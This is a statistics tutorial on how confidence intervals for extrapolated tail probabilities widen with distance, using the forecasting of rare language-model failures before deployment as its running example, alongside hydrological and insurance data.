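# Confidence intervals for tail probabilities extrapolated many orders of magnitude

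## What is estimated, and what an interval for it claims

A tail probability, or exceedance probability, is the probability p that a random draw exceeds a given high level. Hydrologists estimate tail probabilities for floods, coastal engineers for storm surges, and AI developers for rare failures of language models. These events are usually rarer than anything in the data, so practitioners fit a curve to the highest observed values and extend it, sometimes by many orders of magnitude in probability. A confidence interval gives a range for the resulting estimate. The further the curve extends past the data, the wider the interval becomes and the more the estimate depends on the curve having the right form.

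Language models are an extreme case of this problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), work done mostly at Anthropic, puts the usual test at hundreds to thousands of queries and the volume after release at billions a day. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) counted an average of 2.627 billion messages a day from consumer accounts in the week to 26 June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. The count excludes business, enterprise and education accounts. Daily volume is probably higher now, because ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion people using it.

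At 2.6 billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion queries will happen two or three times a day. A test of 10,000 queries has about one chance in 100,000 of containing even one such failure. The developer therefore has to estimate the probability of events that are almost certainly missing from the test.

### The bound that needs no tail model

Suppose a developer runs n = 10,000 queries and sees no failure. We assume the queries are independent draws from the deployment distribution, which is the mix of queries users will send after release. Jones and colleagues make the same assumption about the mix. They note that beta-test data can bring a test closer to real use but cannot capture how queries change over time.

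If each query fails with probability p, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With n = 10,000, the bound is 3 in 10,000. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. Lower rates are compatible with the result. For example, at 2 failures in 10,000, a clean test happens 14% of the time.

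For a product at the scale of ChatGPT, this bound is close to useless. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean nearly 800,000 failures a day at the mid-2025 volume. To bring the bound down to one in a billion, the developer would need 3 billion queries without a failure, which is more than a full day of that traffic. A better analysis of the same passes and fails would not help, because a true rate just under the bound could have produced the same clean test. Tightening the bound without more queries takes more information from each query and an assumption about what lies past the data. Regions without data provide no information, so any statistical guarantee there requires an additional assumption (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*).

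### Risk scores

A risk score is a continuous measure of how close a query came to failing, which a pass alone does not show. The evaluation set is the n queries that the developer scores before release.

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a model's sampled answer to one fixed query shows the behavior. Language models choose their answers partly at random, so a model may refuse a request for dangerous instructions 999 times and comply once. Sampling many answers to the same query and counting the bad ones estimates this probability directly. Computing the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful answer takes less computation, only a single pass through the model, but that answer may poorly represent all the harmful answers the model could give.

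Elicitation probabilities cannot exceed 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability q to the score −ln(−ln q), which is unbounded. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behavior scores −2.6, one with a 1% chance scores −1.5, one with a 50% chance scores 0.4, and one with a 99% chance scores 4.6.

The developer still has to decide what counts as a failure. One option is to fix a level on the score and say that a query fails when it exceeds that level. If the level is set at an even chance of eliciting the behavior, for example, a failing query elicits it routinely. The other option is to treat each answer as a random draw, in which case many queries with tiny elicitation probabilities can make a failure somewhere nearly certain. Jones and colleagues forecast failures under both definitions. The numerical example below uses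 the simpler option, a fixed level, so the tail probability of interest is the probability that a random query scores above that level.

### The fitted tail

The fit uses only the highest scores in the evaluation set. Of the n observations, it keeps the k that lie above a high threshold u, called the exceedances. In practice the analyst usually picks k, which then determines u, so with k = 100, u is the 101st highest score. A smaller k increases random error because there are fewer data to fit, while a larger k can add systematic error by including ordinary observations that may not follow the tail's pattern.

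To the amounts by which the exceedances pass u, the analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve with two parameters: a scale σ, which sets the units, and a shape γ, which fixes the kind of tail. The estimated probability of exceeding a level x above the threshold is then

p(x) = (k/n) · (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

The factor k/n is the share of observations that pass the threshold. The rest of the formula estimates the chance that an observation, having passed u, goes on to pass x as well. When γ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential decay:

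p(x) = (k/n) · exp(−(x − u)/σ).

A positive γ gives a heavy tail, which falls off more slowly than any exponential. A negative γ gives a tail that ends at u − σ/γ, beyond which the estimated probability is exactly zero.

Engelke and colleagues explain that, for a large majority of well-known distributions, the rescaled exceedances over a threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, much as averages approach a normal distribution. An analyst can therefore use the generalized Pareto distribution without knowing which distribution the scores came from, provided the threshold is high enough.

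The tutorial *Likelihood based inference for univariate extremes* fits the tail of daily rainfall at Maiquetia airport in Venezuela from 1961 to 1998. A threshold of 20 leaves 216 exceedances, 6.04% of the days with rain, and the fit gives σ = 15.58 and γ = 0.109. The estimated probability that a rainy day brings more than 100 is then 0.0604 × (1 + 0.109 × 80/15.58)^(−1/0.109), or about one in a thousand. The standard error of the shape γ is 0.078, so 216 exceedances are too few to tell whether the tail is exponential or heavy, but this hardly matters for a probability near one in a thousand.

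It matters more as the target gets rarer, and the extrapolation factor measures how much rarer:

d = k/(np).

This is the number of times rarer the target event is than passing the threshold. In the rainfall case d is about 60. It also simplifies the inverse problem, where the analyst fixes a probability and wants the level. The return level, or extreme quantile, is the level that draws exceed on average once in N, that is, with probability p = 1/N. Solving the tail formula for x gives

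x = u + (σ/γ) · (d^γ − 1), and for γ = 0, x = u + σ ln d.

Sample size and target probability enter this formula only through d, by way of the ratio k/n. The shape is an exponent on d, which causes problems when d is large.

### A running example

The developer with 10,000 queries has given each one a risk score and kept the top 100. Measuring scores from the threshold in units of the fitted scale simplifies the arithmetic, since u = 0 and σ = 1. In the base case the fitted shape is 0, which makes the tail exponential, as Jones and colleagues also assume for their scores.

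| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Scored queries, n | 10,000 |
| Exceedances, k | 100 |
| Share above the threshold, k/n | 1 in 100 |
| Fitted scale and shape | σ = 1, γ = 0 |
| Failure level | 16.1 |
| Estimated probability of failure, p | 1 in a billion |
| Extrapolation factor, d | 10^7 (seven decades) |
| 95% upper bound with no tail model, 3/n | 3 in 10,000 |

The return-level formula gives a failure level of ln(10^7), or 16.1. Under the same curve, the highest of the 10,000 scores would be about 5.2 on average, less than a third of the way from the threshold to the failure level. The scores cover roughly the two decades of probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the remaining five decades contain no observations.

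The tail estimate is 300,000 times lower than the bound of 3 in 10,000, though both come from the same 10,000 queries. Most of that improvement depends on assuming that the pattern in the top 100 scores continues to a level three times as far out as the highest score. We can estimate the slope of the line from these scores, but we can't use them to confirm that the line stays straight beyond them.

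The extrapolated level depends strongly on the shape γ. With the scale held fixed, the level that one query in a billion exceeds is 16.1 if γ = 0, 40.1 if γ = 0.1, and 8.0 if γ = −0.1. In the last case, no query can exceed 10. A developer whose product fails at 16.1 would call it safe if γ = −0.1 but expect many failures a day if γ = 0.1. Uncertainty in γ is the main reason that intervals widen so fast with extrapolation distance.

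### What the 95 percent refers to

Another 10,000 queries from the same distribution would have given different top scores, a different fit and a different estimate of p. A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a fixed procedure. The procedure's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%. Any one computed interval either contains the true value or does not, so the 95% is not the probability that it does.

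The coverage of the 3/n bound can be calculated without simulation. That bound applies to a test with no failures. The same recipe gives an upper bound of about 4.7/n after one failure in n queries, and higher bounds after more failures. With 10,000 queries and a true rate of 4 in 10,000, the interval misses the true rate only when the test has no failures. This happens 1.8% of the time, so coverage is about 98%. If the true rate is just above 3 in 10,000, the interval misses it 5% of the time. If it is 2 in 10,000, the interval never misses, because the upper bound is always at least 3 in 10,000. Coverage depends on the true rate, which is unknown, but the recipe is sound because coverage is at least 95% whatever that rate is.

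Intervals for extrapolated tails come without such a guarantee. The standard methods rely on approximations that become accurate as k grows, and 100 exceedances may not be enough when the target lies seven orders of magnitude away. The actual coverage can then fall below the nominal 95%. Statisticians check coverage by generating many samples from a distribution with a known tail, applying the method to each, and counting how often the interval contains the true value. The result applies only to the simulated distributions, and real risk scores may not come from any of them.

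As the rainfall tutorial points out, an analyst can put an interval on how often a fixed level is exceeded or on how bad the worst case in a fixed period will typically be. Builders of sea walls tend to need the level, since they choose the height of the wall. For a language model with a defined failure level, the analyst needs an interval for p, which measures how often queries exceed that level, and the upper end of the interval matters most.

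To compute a credible interval, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over p that expresses which values are plausible before the test, and updates it with the data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated probability. Someone who accepts the prior can therefore say that p lies in the interval with probability 95%. Many people mistakenly interpret a confidence interval this way.

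In simple problems, Bayesian credible limits and confidence limits can agree almost exactly. After a test of 10,000 queries with no failures, a prior that treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of 3 in 10,000, the same as the confidence limit. Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives 1.9 in 10,000. The difference is small by the standards of this problem, but it shows that the prior affects the limit even with 10,000 observations. At one in a billion, where the data provide much less information, the prior can affect it much more.

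The tail probability p is a fixed unknown quantity, so an interval for it is a confidence or credible interval. A prediction interval is for a future random outcome, such as the highest score among the next billion queries in a deployment. That score would still be random even if the tail were known exactly.

The rainfall tutorial considers the level that annual maxima exceed on average once in T years. Over T years, the probability of no exceedance is 36.8%, of exactly one 36.8%, of two 18.4%, of three 6.1% and of four 1.5%. The same probabilities apply to the number of failures in a billion queries when each query has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. A developer who knew that p was one in a billion would still face a 63% chance of at least one failure in the next billion queries and a 26% chance of two or more. On a single day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, the chance of at least one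 would be 93%.

The same reasoning gives a range for the highest score. The return level in the running example is 16.1, and if the exponential tail were exactly right, the highest of a billion scores would fall between 14.8 and 19.8 with 95% probability. The worst query in any one simulated deployment is random in the same way, so when Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts, they split their generated queries into as many separate pairs of evaluation and deployment sets as the supply allowed and made a forecast for each pair.

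A prediction interval from real data has to account for both this luck and the uncertainty about the tail, so it is wider than the range from 14.8 to 19.8. More evaluation queries reduce only the uncertainty about the tail. With enough of them, a confidence interval for p would shrink towards a single value, but the prediction interval for the highest score would stay at least five units wide.

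## How interval width grows with the distance extrapolated

A confidence interval for p narrows as the number of exceedances grows and widens as the target moves further from the threshold. How fast it widens depends mostly on whether the analyst knows the shape γ beforehand or estimates it from the same exceedances. In the running example, with 100 exceedances and a target seven decades past the threshold, the 95% interval extends about 1.4 decades to each side of the estimate if the shape is known. If the shape is estimated from the data, the same method gives an upper limit above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

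### When the analyst knows the shape

Suppose the analyst knows that γ = 0. The exceedances, which are the amounts by which scores pass the threshold, then follow an exponential distribution, and only the scale σ is unknown. The usual estimate, σ̂, is the average of the k exceedances. An exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so σ̂ has a standard error of σ/√k, which is 10% of σ when k = 100.

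The estimated tail probability at the failure level x satisfies

ln p̂ = ln(k/n) − (x − u)/σ̂.

By the definition of d, the true value of (x − u)/σ is ln d. If σ̂ is too large by a fraction ε, the error in ln p̂ is

ln p̂ − ln p = ln d − (ln d)/(1 + ε) ≈ ε ln d.

Since ε has a standard error of 1/√k, the standard error of ln p̂ is about

(ln d)/√k.

On a plot of log probability against score, the fitted tail is a straight line that starts at the threshold. If its slope is off by 10%, the line is off by 10% of the number of decades extrapolated, or 0.7 decades after seven. The slope's relative standard error is 1/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold, so the half-width of a 95% interval, in decades, is 1.96/√k times the number of decades extrapolated. With k = 100, the half-width grows by 0.196 decades for each decade extrapolated.

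For the running example, the half-width is 1.37 decades, a factor of 24, so the interval runs from 0.04 to 24 failures per billion queries. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, that is between one failure every nine days and about 60 a day.

The threshold u is an observed score, so it varies from sample to sample. This adds an error of about 1/√k to ln p̂. The error does not grow with the distance extrapolated, so including it increases the half-width only from 1.372 to 1.375 decades.

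The approximation ε ln d drops a factor of 1 + ε. For exponential data, 2kσ̂/σ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom exactly, which gives an exact interval of 0.037 to 20 per billion. The simple formula is good enough here, even at seven decades, provided that the tail is exponential over the whole extrapolated range.

### Heavy tails and Weissman's estimator

The same rate, (ln d)/√k, turns up in the oldest standard method for heavy tails. Weissman's estimator, from 1978, treats the tail above u as a pure power law, so that the return level for an event d times rarer than the threshold is

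x̂ = u · d^γ̂.

The analyst estimates γ by the Hill estimator, which is the average of ln(X/u) over the k exceedances X. *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*, a set of lecture notes, derives its variance and gives a standard error of γ/√k. Taking logarithms, ln x̂ = ln u + γ̂ ln d, so the relative error of the return level is about

γ (ln d)/√k.

*Improving precipitation forecasts using extreme quantile regression* (2018) gives the approximation that converts an error in γ̂ to a relative error in x̂. The factor d^(γ̂−γ) equals exp((γ̂ − γ) ln d), which is close to 1 + (γ̂ − γ) ln d only when (ln d)/√k is small. In *Confidence Regions for High Quantiles of a Heavy Tailed Distribution*, Peng and Qi (2006) keep the error on the log scale, so their interval runs from the estimate divided by a factor to the estimate multiplied by the same factor.

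One real example is a set of 2,156 Danish fire losses of over one million kroner, from 1980 to 1990. Earlier analyses put the tail index, which is 1/γ, between 1 and 2. If it is 1.5, the top 100 losses can be used to estimate the loss that one fire in a thousand exceeds. Those 100 losses are 4.6% of the sample, so d, the ratio of that share to the target probability, is 46. The 95% interval then runs from the estimate divided by 1.65 to the estimate multiplied by 1.65. At d = 10^7, the same 100 losses would give a factor of about 8 instead of 1.65.

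Peng and Qi also calculated how far this interval's coverage falls below its nominal level. For a 95% interval, the leading term of the shortfall is 0.115/(ln d)², which comes from ignoring the error in the threshold. It is about 2 percentage points at d = 10 and 0.04 percentage points at d = 10^7. They call the interval's accuracy poor in general, because the shortfall shrinks only as the inverse square of a logarithm as samples grow. Their formula has a separate term for bias, which can be much larger.

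Weissman's estimator and the exponential case have the same rate because they are the same calculation. The logarithm of a power-law variable has an exponential tail, and according to the lecture notes, Weissman's original derivation was on the logarithmic scale. Conversely, the score that Jones and colleagues use, −ln(−ln q), is the logarithm of 1/(−ln q). Extrapolating the score along a straight line is therefore the same as extrapolating 1/(−ln q) along a power law, and the tail probability has the same standard error either way.

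The Hill estimator has low error, but it depends on where zero is. If the threshold is 10 and the largest loss is 100, their ratio is 10. Adding 90 to every observation reduces the ratio to 1.9, although the shape of the tail has not changed. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, note this weakness but use the estimator anyway, because a common alternative that does not depend on the zero point has high variance for heavy tails. The weakness matters for most risk scores because, unlike money, they have no natural zero.

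The generalized Pareto distribution avoids the problem by fitting the scale separately. According to the lecture notes, its shape estimate has a standard error of (1 + γ)/√k, compared with γ/√k for the Hill estimator. The generalized Pareto standard error is six times as large at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0 it is 1/√k, or 0.1 with 100 exceedances.

### When the shape comes from the data

An error of 0.1 in the shape is enough to halve the return level in the running example or to multiply it by 2.5.

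For the tail probability, we write z = (x − u)/σ for the distance to the failure level in units of the scale. When γ is near zero,

ln p = ln(k/n) − z + γz²/2 − γ²z³/3 + ...

An error in the scale tilts the line, and its effect grows with z. An error in the shape bends the line, and its effect grows with z². Since z = ln d when γ = 0, the standard error of ln p̂ from the shape alone is

(ln d)²/(2√k).

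In the running example, (ln d)²/2 is 130. Multiplying this by the shape's standard error of 0.1 gives a standard error of 13 natural-log units, or 5.6 decades, so the 95% half-width is 11 decades.

This is the leading term, which dominates when d is large enough. A fuller calculation includes the errors in the scale and the threshold. The lecture notes give the variances for a maximum likelihood fit. At γ = 0 they are 2σ²/k for the scale and 1/k for the shape, with a covariance of −σ/k. The covariance is negative because a sample that makes the tail look too heavy tends to make the scale look too small, and the two errors partly cancel. With L = ln d, the standard error of ln p̂ becomes

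√(L⁴/4 − L³ + 2L² + 1) / √k.

The table gives 95% half-widths in decades for k = 100 and a true shape of 0.

| Extrapolation factor d | Shape known | Shape estimated, leading term | Shape estimated, all terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10^5 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 10^7 | 1.4 | 11.1 | 9.8 |

Extrapolating seven decades instead of three multiplies the half-width on the log scale by 2.3 if the shape is known and by about 6 if it must be estimated. At d = 10^7, estimating the shape makes the log-scale interval seven times as wide. The large entries should not be reported as intervals, because the formula that produced them no longer applies at those distances, for reasons given below.

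### Positive, zero and negative shapes

Growth with the square of ln d is specific to tails with a shape parameter of zero. For other shapes, growth can be much slower or much faster, and it differs between the return level and the tail probability.

The return level is x = u + σ(d^γ − 1)/γ, so its sensitivity to the shape is the derivative of (d^γ − 1)/γ with respect to γ. That derivative is

q_γ(d) = ∫ s^(γ−1) ln s ds, with s running from 1 to d.

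An error δ in the shape parameter changes the return level by about σ · q_γ(d) · δ. (The subscripted q is not the elicitation probability.)

To turn an error in the level into an error in the probability, one needs the steepness of the tail at the target. Near a level with extrapolation factor d, ln p falls by 1/(σd^γ) for each unit of score. Dividing gives the second function,

w_γ(d) = d^(−γ) · q_γ(d),

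and an error δ in the shape changes ln p by about w_γ(d) · δ. Both functions appear in Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020), in *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, whose supplement gives the growth of q_γ for large d. Multiplying by d^(−γ) gives the growth of w_γ.

| Shape | Error of the return level, q_γ(d) | Relative error of p, w_γ(d) |
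|---|---|---|
| γ > 0 | d^γ (ln d)/γ | (ln d)/γ |
| γ = 0 | (ln d)²/2 | (ln d)²/2 |
| γ < 0 | 1/γ² (bounded) | d^\|γ\|/γ² |

These are limits for large d, and they can be far from the true values at moderate distances. At γ = 0.2 and d = 10^7, for example, (ln d)/γ is 81 while w_γ(d) is 57. The next table therefore lists the exact values of both functions.

| Quantity | Shape | d = 10^3 | d = 10^5 | d = 10^7 |
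|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return level, q_γ(d) | 0.2 | 63 | 351 | 1,420 |
| | 0 | 24 | 66 | 130 |
| | −0.2 | 10 | 17 | 21 |
| Tail probability, w_γ(d) | 0.2 | 16 | 35 | 57 |
| | 0 | 24 | 66 | 130 |
| | −0.2 | 40 | 167 | 522 |

A heavy tail makes the level hard to estimate and the probability comparatively easy. A tail with a finite upper limit has the opposite effect, so the order reverses between the two halves of the table.

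When the tail has a finite endpoint, the standard error of a return level levels off with distance because the tail is so steep near the endpoint that all very rare levels lie close to it. With σ = 1 and γ = −0.2, the tail ends 5 units above the threshold. The level exceeded 10^7 times less often than the threshold (d = 10^7) is 4.80 units above it, and the level for d = 10^9 is 4.92 units above it. The error of any extreme return level therefore can't be much larger than the error of the endpoint. With 100 exceedances, the standard error of the level is about 0.5 at d = 10^3 and 1.2 at d = 10^7, and it approaches about 1.55 as d grows.

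The same crowding makes the probability very hard to estimate. The level 4.80 is only 0.2 units below the endpoint. If the analyst puts the endpoint 0.2 too low, the estimated probability is zero. If the analyst puts it 0.2 too high and gets the shape right, the estimate is 27 times too large. The standard error of the endpoint is almost eight times as large as either of these errors.

Far into the tail, the probability falls more slowly with the level when the tail is heavy than when γ = −0.2. At γ = 0.2, the level is 74 for d = 10^6 and 121 for d = 10^7, so an error of 47 units in the level changes the probability by only a factor of 10. At γ = 0, a factor of 10 in the probability corresponds to 2.3 units at every distance, which is why q and w coincide.

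A finite limit therefore helps the builder of a sea wall, who needs the return level. For a developer with a fixed failure level, a negative shape means that extreme scores are rarer, but it widens the interval because the estimate is so sensitive to the fit. The estimate is also most likely to be exactly zero when the shape is negative. Such a zero mostly reflects where the fitted curve ends, so it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

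### What the theorems require

The growth rates come from a series of asymptotic theorems, which describe the limit as the sample grows. Dekkers and de Haan (1989), in *On the Estimation of the Extreme-Value Index and Large Quantile Estimation*, derived an early asymptotic confidence interval for a large quantile under general conditions on the tail. The standard reference is Laurens de Haan and Ana Ferreira's 2006 textbook. In their online corrections (2010), they credit its theorem on extreme quantiles to a 1993 paper by de Haan and Rootzén.

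Litvinova and Silvapulle restate the companion theorem on tail probabilities. As the sample grows, the quantity

(√k / w_γ(d)) · (p̂/p − 1)

approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Its variance at γ = 0 is 1, which is where the leading-term half-widths above come from. For positive shapes the variance is 1 + γ² with the moment-based estimators that they use.

The theorem has four main conditions:

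- The number of exceedances k goes to infinity while the share k/n goes to zero.
- The distribution approaches its generalized Pareto limit fast enough that bias is negligible next to the random error.
- The shape is greater than −1/2.
- The ratio w_γ(d)/√k goes to zero.

The last condition limits how far one can extrapolate. The theorem describes the relative error of the estimate, p̂/p − 1, which is roughly w_γ(d)/√k in size. This error can't go below −1, because p̂ can't be negative, so a normal distribution can describe it only while it is small. In the running example, w is 130 and √k is 10, so the theorem would give the relative error a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 13. Nearly half of that distribution would lie below −1, where p̂ is negative.

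Computing the interval on the log scale, as in the table of half-widths, removes the negative values but allows upper limits above 1. The estimate is 10^(−9), so a half-width of 11 decades puts the upper limit at about 100, and even the version with all terms gives 6. The failure level is above the threshold, so the probability of exceeding it can't be much more than 1 in 100. The 3/n bound, which uses only the count of failures and ignores the scores, gives a tighter upper limit, 5.5 decades above the estimate.

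The straight-line approximation is badly wrong for a change of one standard error in γ, or 0.1. It predicts that p moves by 5.6 decades either way. Recomputing p directly, with the scale held fixed, a shape of 0.1 gives a probability of 6.8 in 10 million at the failure level, which is 2.8 decades above the estimate, or half the predicted change. A shape of −0.1 ends the tail at 10, below the failure level, so the probability is zero instead of 5.6 decades below the estimate.

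If the true shape is 0 and the errors in shape and scale are roughly normal, about one sample in four would produce a fitted tail that ends before 16.1. The developer would then estimate a failure rate of zero when the true rate is one in a billion. No symmetric interval works around an estimate of zero, which is partly why statisticians use methods such as profile likelihood.

The condition on w also depends on the shape. (ln d)/√k must stay small for a positive shape, and (ln d)²/√k for a zero shape. Logarithms grow slowly, so in the limit the analyst can aim at events vastly rarer than anything in the sample. For a negative shape, d^|γ| must stay small against √k, which limits d to less than a fixed power of k. At γ = −1/2, d would have to grow more slowly than k. Since d = k/(np), the expected number of target events in the sample, np, would then grow without limit, leaving no need to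 extrapolate. Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, also impose a lower limit of −1/2, but because the standard measure of how much the data reveal about the parameters breaks down below it.

Published simulations provide little reassurance about long extrapolations. Litvinova and Silvapulle tested samples of 200 and 1,000 with np no smaller than 0.25, which corresponds to d = 400 with 100 exceedances. Peng and Qi stopped at d = 300. These simulations cover extrapolation by two or three orders of magnitude, but the running example needs seven. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) reports that extrapolation becomes unstable when too few extreme observations support it, and calls this an "inherent applicability boundary" of the approach.

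The rainfall data from Maiquetia are on the safer side of that boundary. For the probability that a rainy day brings more than 100, w is 7 and √k is 15. That ratio isn't tiny, but a symmetric interval on the log scale would be a sensible first approximation.

The variances so far also assume independent observations. Carl and colleagues study time series in which one extreme value makes another soon afterwards more likely. They show that this multiplies the variance of the shape estimate by a factor that adds up the dependencies. If each exceedance had an even chance of being followed directly by another, with no dependence at longer gaps, the variance would double and the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide. The same problem could arise in an evaluation set with several near-identical queries, or several turns from the same conversation, where 100 exceedances might carry only as much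 information as 50 independent ones.

Carl and colleagues also stress that the generalized Pareto model is exact only in the limit, so it is only an approximation at any fixed threshold. The widths in this section do not include the resulting bias.

### How many exceedances a useful interval needs

Solving the width formulas for k gives the sample size a developer would need. The goal is a half-width of one decade, so that the interval runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate. The table uses the leading term and a true shape of zero.

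| Extrapolation factor d | Exceedances needed, shape known | Exceedances needed, shape estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 35 | 410 |
| 10^5 | 96 | 3,200 |
| 10^7 | 190 | 12,000 |

The required k grows as the square of the number of decades extrapolated when the analyst knows the shape, and as the fourth power when the analyst estimates the shape from the data. Using all terms lowers the last figure from 12,000 to about 9,600.

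The approximation works much better with 12,000 exceedances than with 100. The ratio w/√k is still 1.2, too large to support a statement about p̂/p − 1, but the relevant quantity on the log scale is the standard error of the shape times ln d, which falls from 1.6 to 0.15. With the scale held fixed, shapes 1.96 standard errors above and below zero move the estimate up by 0.8 decades and down by 1.2, so the interval is lopsided but close to the intended size.

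A developer who keeps the threshold at the top 1% of scores needs about 19,000 scored queries if the shape is known to be zero, and around a million if the shape is unknown. A million is 100 times the evaluation set in the running example, and scoring that many queries takes a lot of computation when each score requires many sampled answers. It is still far fewer than the 3 billion clean queries needed for the bound without a tail model.

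One way to change the split between k and n is to keep the 100 highest scores and collect more queries, which raises the threshold and shortens the extrapolation. A half-width of one decade then takes between 350 and 800 million queries, depending on whether the calculation uses all terms or only the leading one, and collecting that many removes most of the benefit of extrapolating.

Lowering the threshold narrows the interval without new queries. Taking the top 1,000 of the same 10,000 scores raises d to 10^8 but cuts the half-width from 1.4 decades to 0.5 when the shape is known, and its leading term from 11 decades to 4.6 when the shape is unknown. But the fit now starts at the 90th percentile, where scores may not yet follow the pattern of the far tail. The width formulas count only random error, so they give a narrower interval at a lower threshold whether or not the estimate is closer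 to the truth. The evaluation set has only 10,000 queries, so it cannot supply 12,000 exceedances at any threshold.

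## Profile likelihood intervals, and why symmetric ones fail

The half-widths given so far come from the delta method, which converts errors in the fitted parameters into an error in a quantity calculated from them. It treats the quantity as a straight-line function of the parameters near the fitted values. For a quantity h that depends on the scale and the shape, the approximate variance is

Var(ĥ) ≈ h_σ² Var(σ̂) + 2 h_σ h_γ Cov(σ̂, γ̂) + h_γ² Var(γ̂),

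where h_σ and h_γ are the slopes of h with respect to σ and γ. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Statisticians also call this a Wald interval.

### What symmetry does to the running example

With all terms included, the standard error of ln p̂ in the running example is 11.5. Because the fitted shape is 0, the return level has the same standard error in units of the scale parameter. An analyst can therefore build symmetric intervals on several scales from the same fit.

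| Quantity with the symmetric interval | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tail probability p | −22 per billion | 24 per billion |
| ln p, converted back to p | 2 in 10^19 | 6 |
| Logit of p, converted back to p | 2 in 10^19 | 0.86 |
| Return level for one in a billion | −6.4 | 38.6 |

As before, the log scale prevents negative probabilities but allows values above 1. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), keeps both limits between 0 and 1, but its upper limit of 0.86 is far above the share of queries that pass the threshold. The lower limit for the return level is below the threshold, although many observed scores are above it.

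The upper limits for p range from 24 per billion to more than 1, depending only on the scale on which the analyst drew the interval. *Confidence Intervals for Exceedance Probabilities with Application to Extreme Ship Motions* (Glotzer, Pipiras and colleagues, 2017) tried the delta method on both p and ln p and found that a normal distribution fit the sampling distribution poorly in either case.

Symmetric intervals are also a problem when both limits are possible values. Belzile and Davison (2021), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, fitted the 142 exceedances of a 27 mm threshold in the Maiquetia rainfall data. They estimated the median of the largest daily rainfall in 50 years, a level exceeded about 270 times less often than the threshold. The estimate is 148 mm, and their 95% interval, computed by the profile likelihood method described below, runs from 109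 to 247 mm, which is 39 mm below the estimate and 99 mm above it. A symmetric interval of the same width would stop at 217 mm, and understating the upper limit is the more serious error.

The choice of method matters much less when the target is inside the range of the data. Belzile and Davison also used records from 1887 to 2019 to estimate the yearly probability that the sea at Venice passes 194 cm, the level of the 1966 flood. The symmetric intervals, computed on the logit scale, were only somewhat wider than the profile intervals.

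### The profile likelihood algorithm

The likelihood is the probability density that a model assigns to the observed data, viewed as a function of the model's parameters. If y₁, ..., y_k are the amounts by which the exceedances pass the threshold, the log-likelihood of the generalized Pareto distribution is

ℓ(σ, γ) = −k ln σ − (1 + 1/γ) Σ ln(1 + γy_i/σ).

The fitted scale and shape are the values that maximize the likelihood. The analyst then computes an interval for the tail probability p at a fixed failure level x.

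1. Record the maximum of ℓ over all values of σ and γ.
2. Pick a candidate value of p and compute its extrapolation factor, d = k/(np).
3. Rewrite the scale in terms of the candidate: σ = γ(x − u)/(d^γ − 1), or (x − u)/ln d when γ = 0. Every curve that satisfies this equation gives the failure level exactly the candidate probability.
4. Maximize ℓ over the one parameter left, γ. The result is the profile log-likelihood of the candidate.
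5. Repeat for other candidates, and keep those whose profile log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum from step 1.

The cutoff of 1.92 is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. As samples grow, the distribution of twice the drop in log-likelihood at the true value approaches that chi-squared distribution, so the drop stays within the cutoff in about 95% of large samples. At a drop of 1.92, the density of the data under the best curve through the candidate value is about 15% of its density under the best curve overall.

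For a return level, the analyst fixes p, and so d, and varies x instead. The equation in step 3 stays the same.

Profile likelihood gives equivalent intervals on any scale. If the interval for p has limits a and b, then the interval for ln p has limits ln a and ln b, and the interval for failures per day has limits a and b multiplied by the daily volume. The interval also can't include impossible values, since every candidate value corresponds to a valid generalized Pareto curve.

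### The profile interval for the running example

Suppose the 100 exceedances follow the fitted exponential curve closely. The table shows the best-fitting curve for each candidate probability and how far its log-likelihood falls below the maximum. All values are approximate.

| Candidate p | Best shape | Best scale | Drop in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.2 |
| 1 in a billion (the estimate) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
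| 1 in 10 million | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 6.6 |

The drop reaches 1.92 at about 9 in a million, which is the upper limit. The curve at that limit has a shape of 0.24 and predicts that two or three of the 100 exceedances will be more than 5.2 above the threshold, while the exponential curve predicts zero or one. A sample of this size is barely enough to tell the two curves apart, but their probabilities at the failure level of 16.1 differ by a factor of 9,000.

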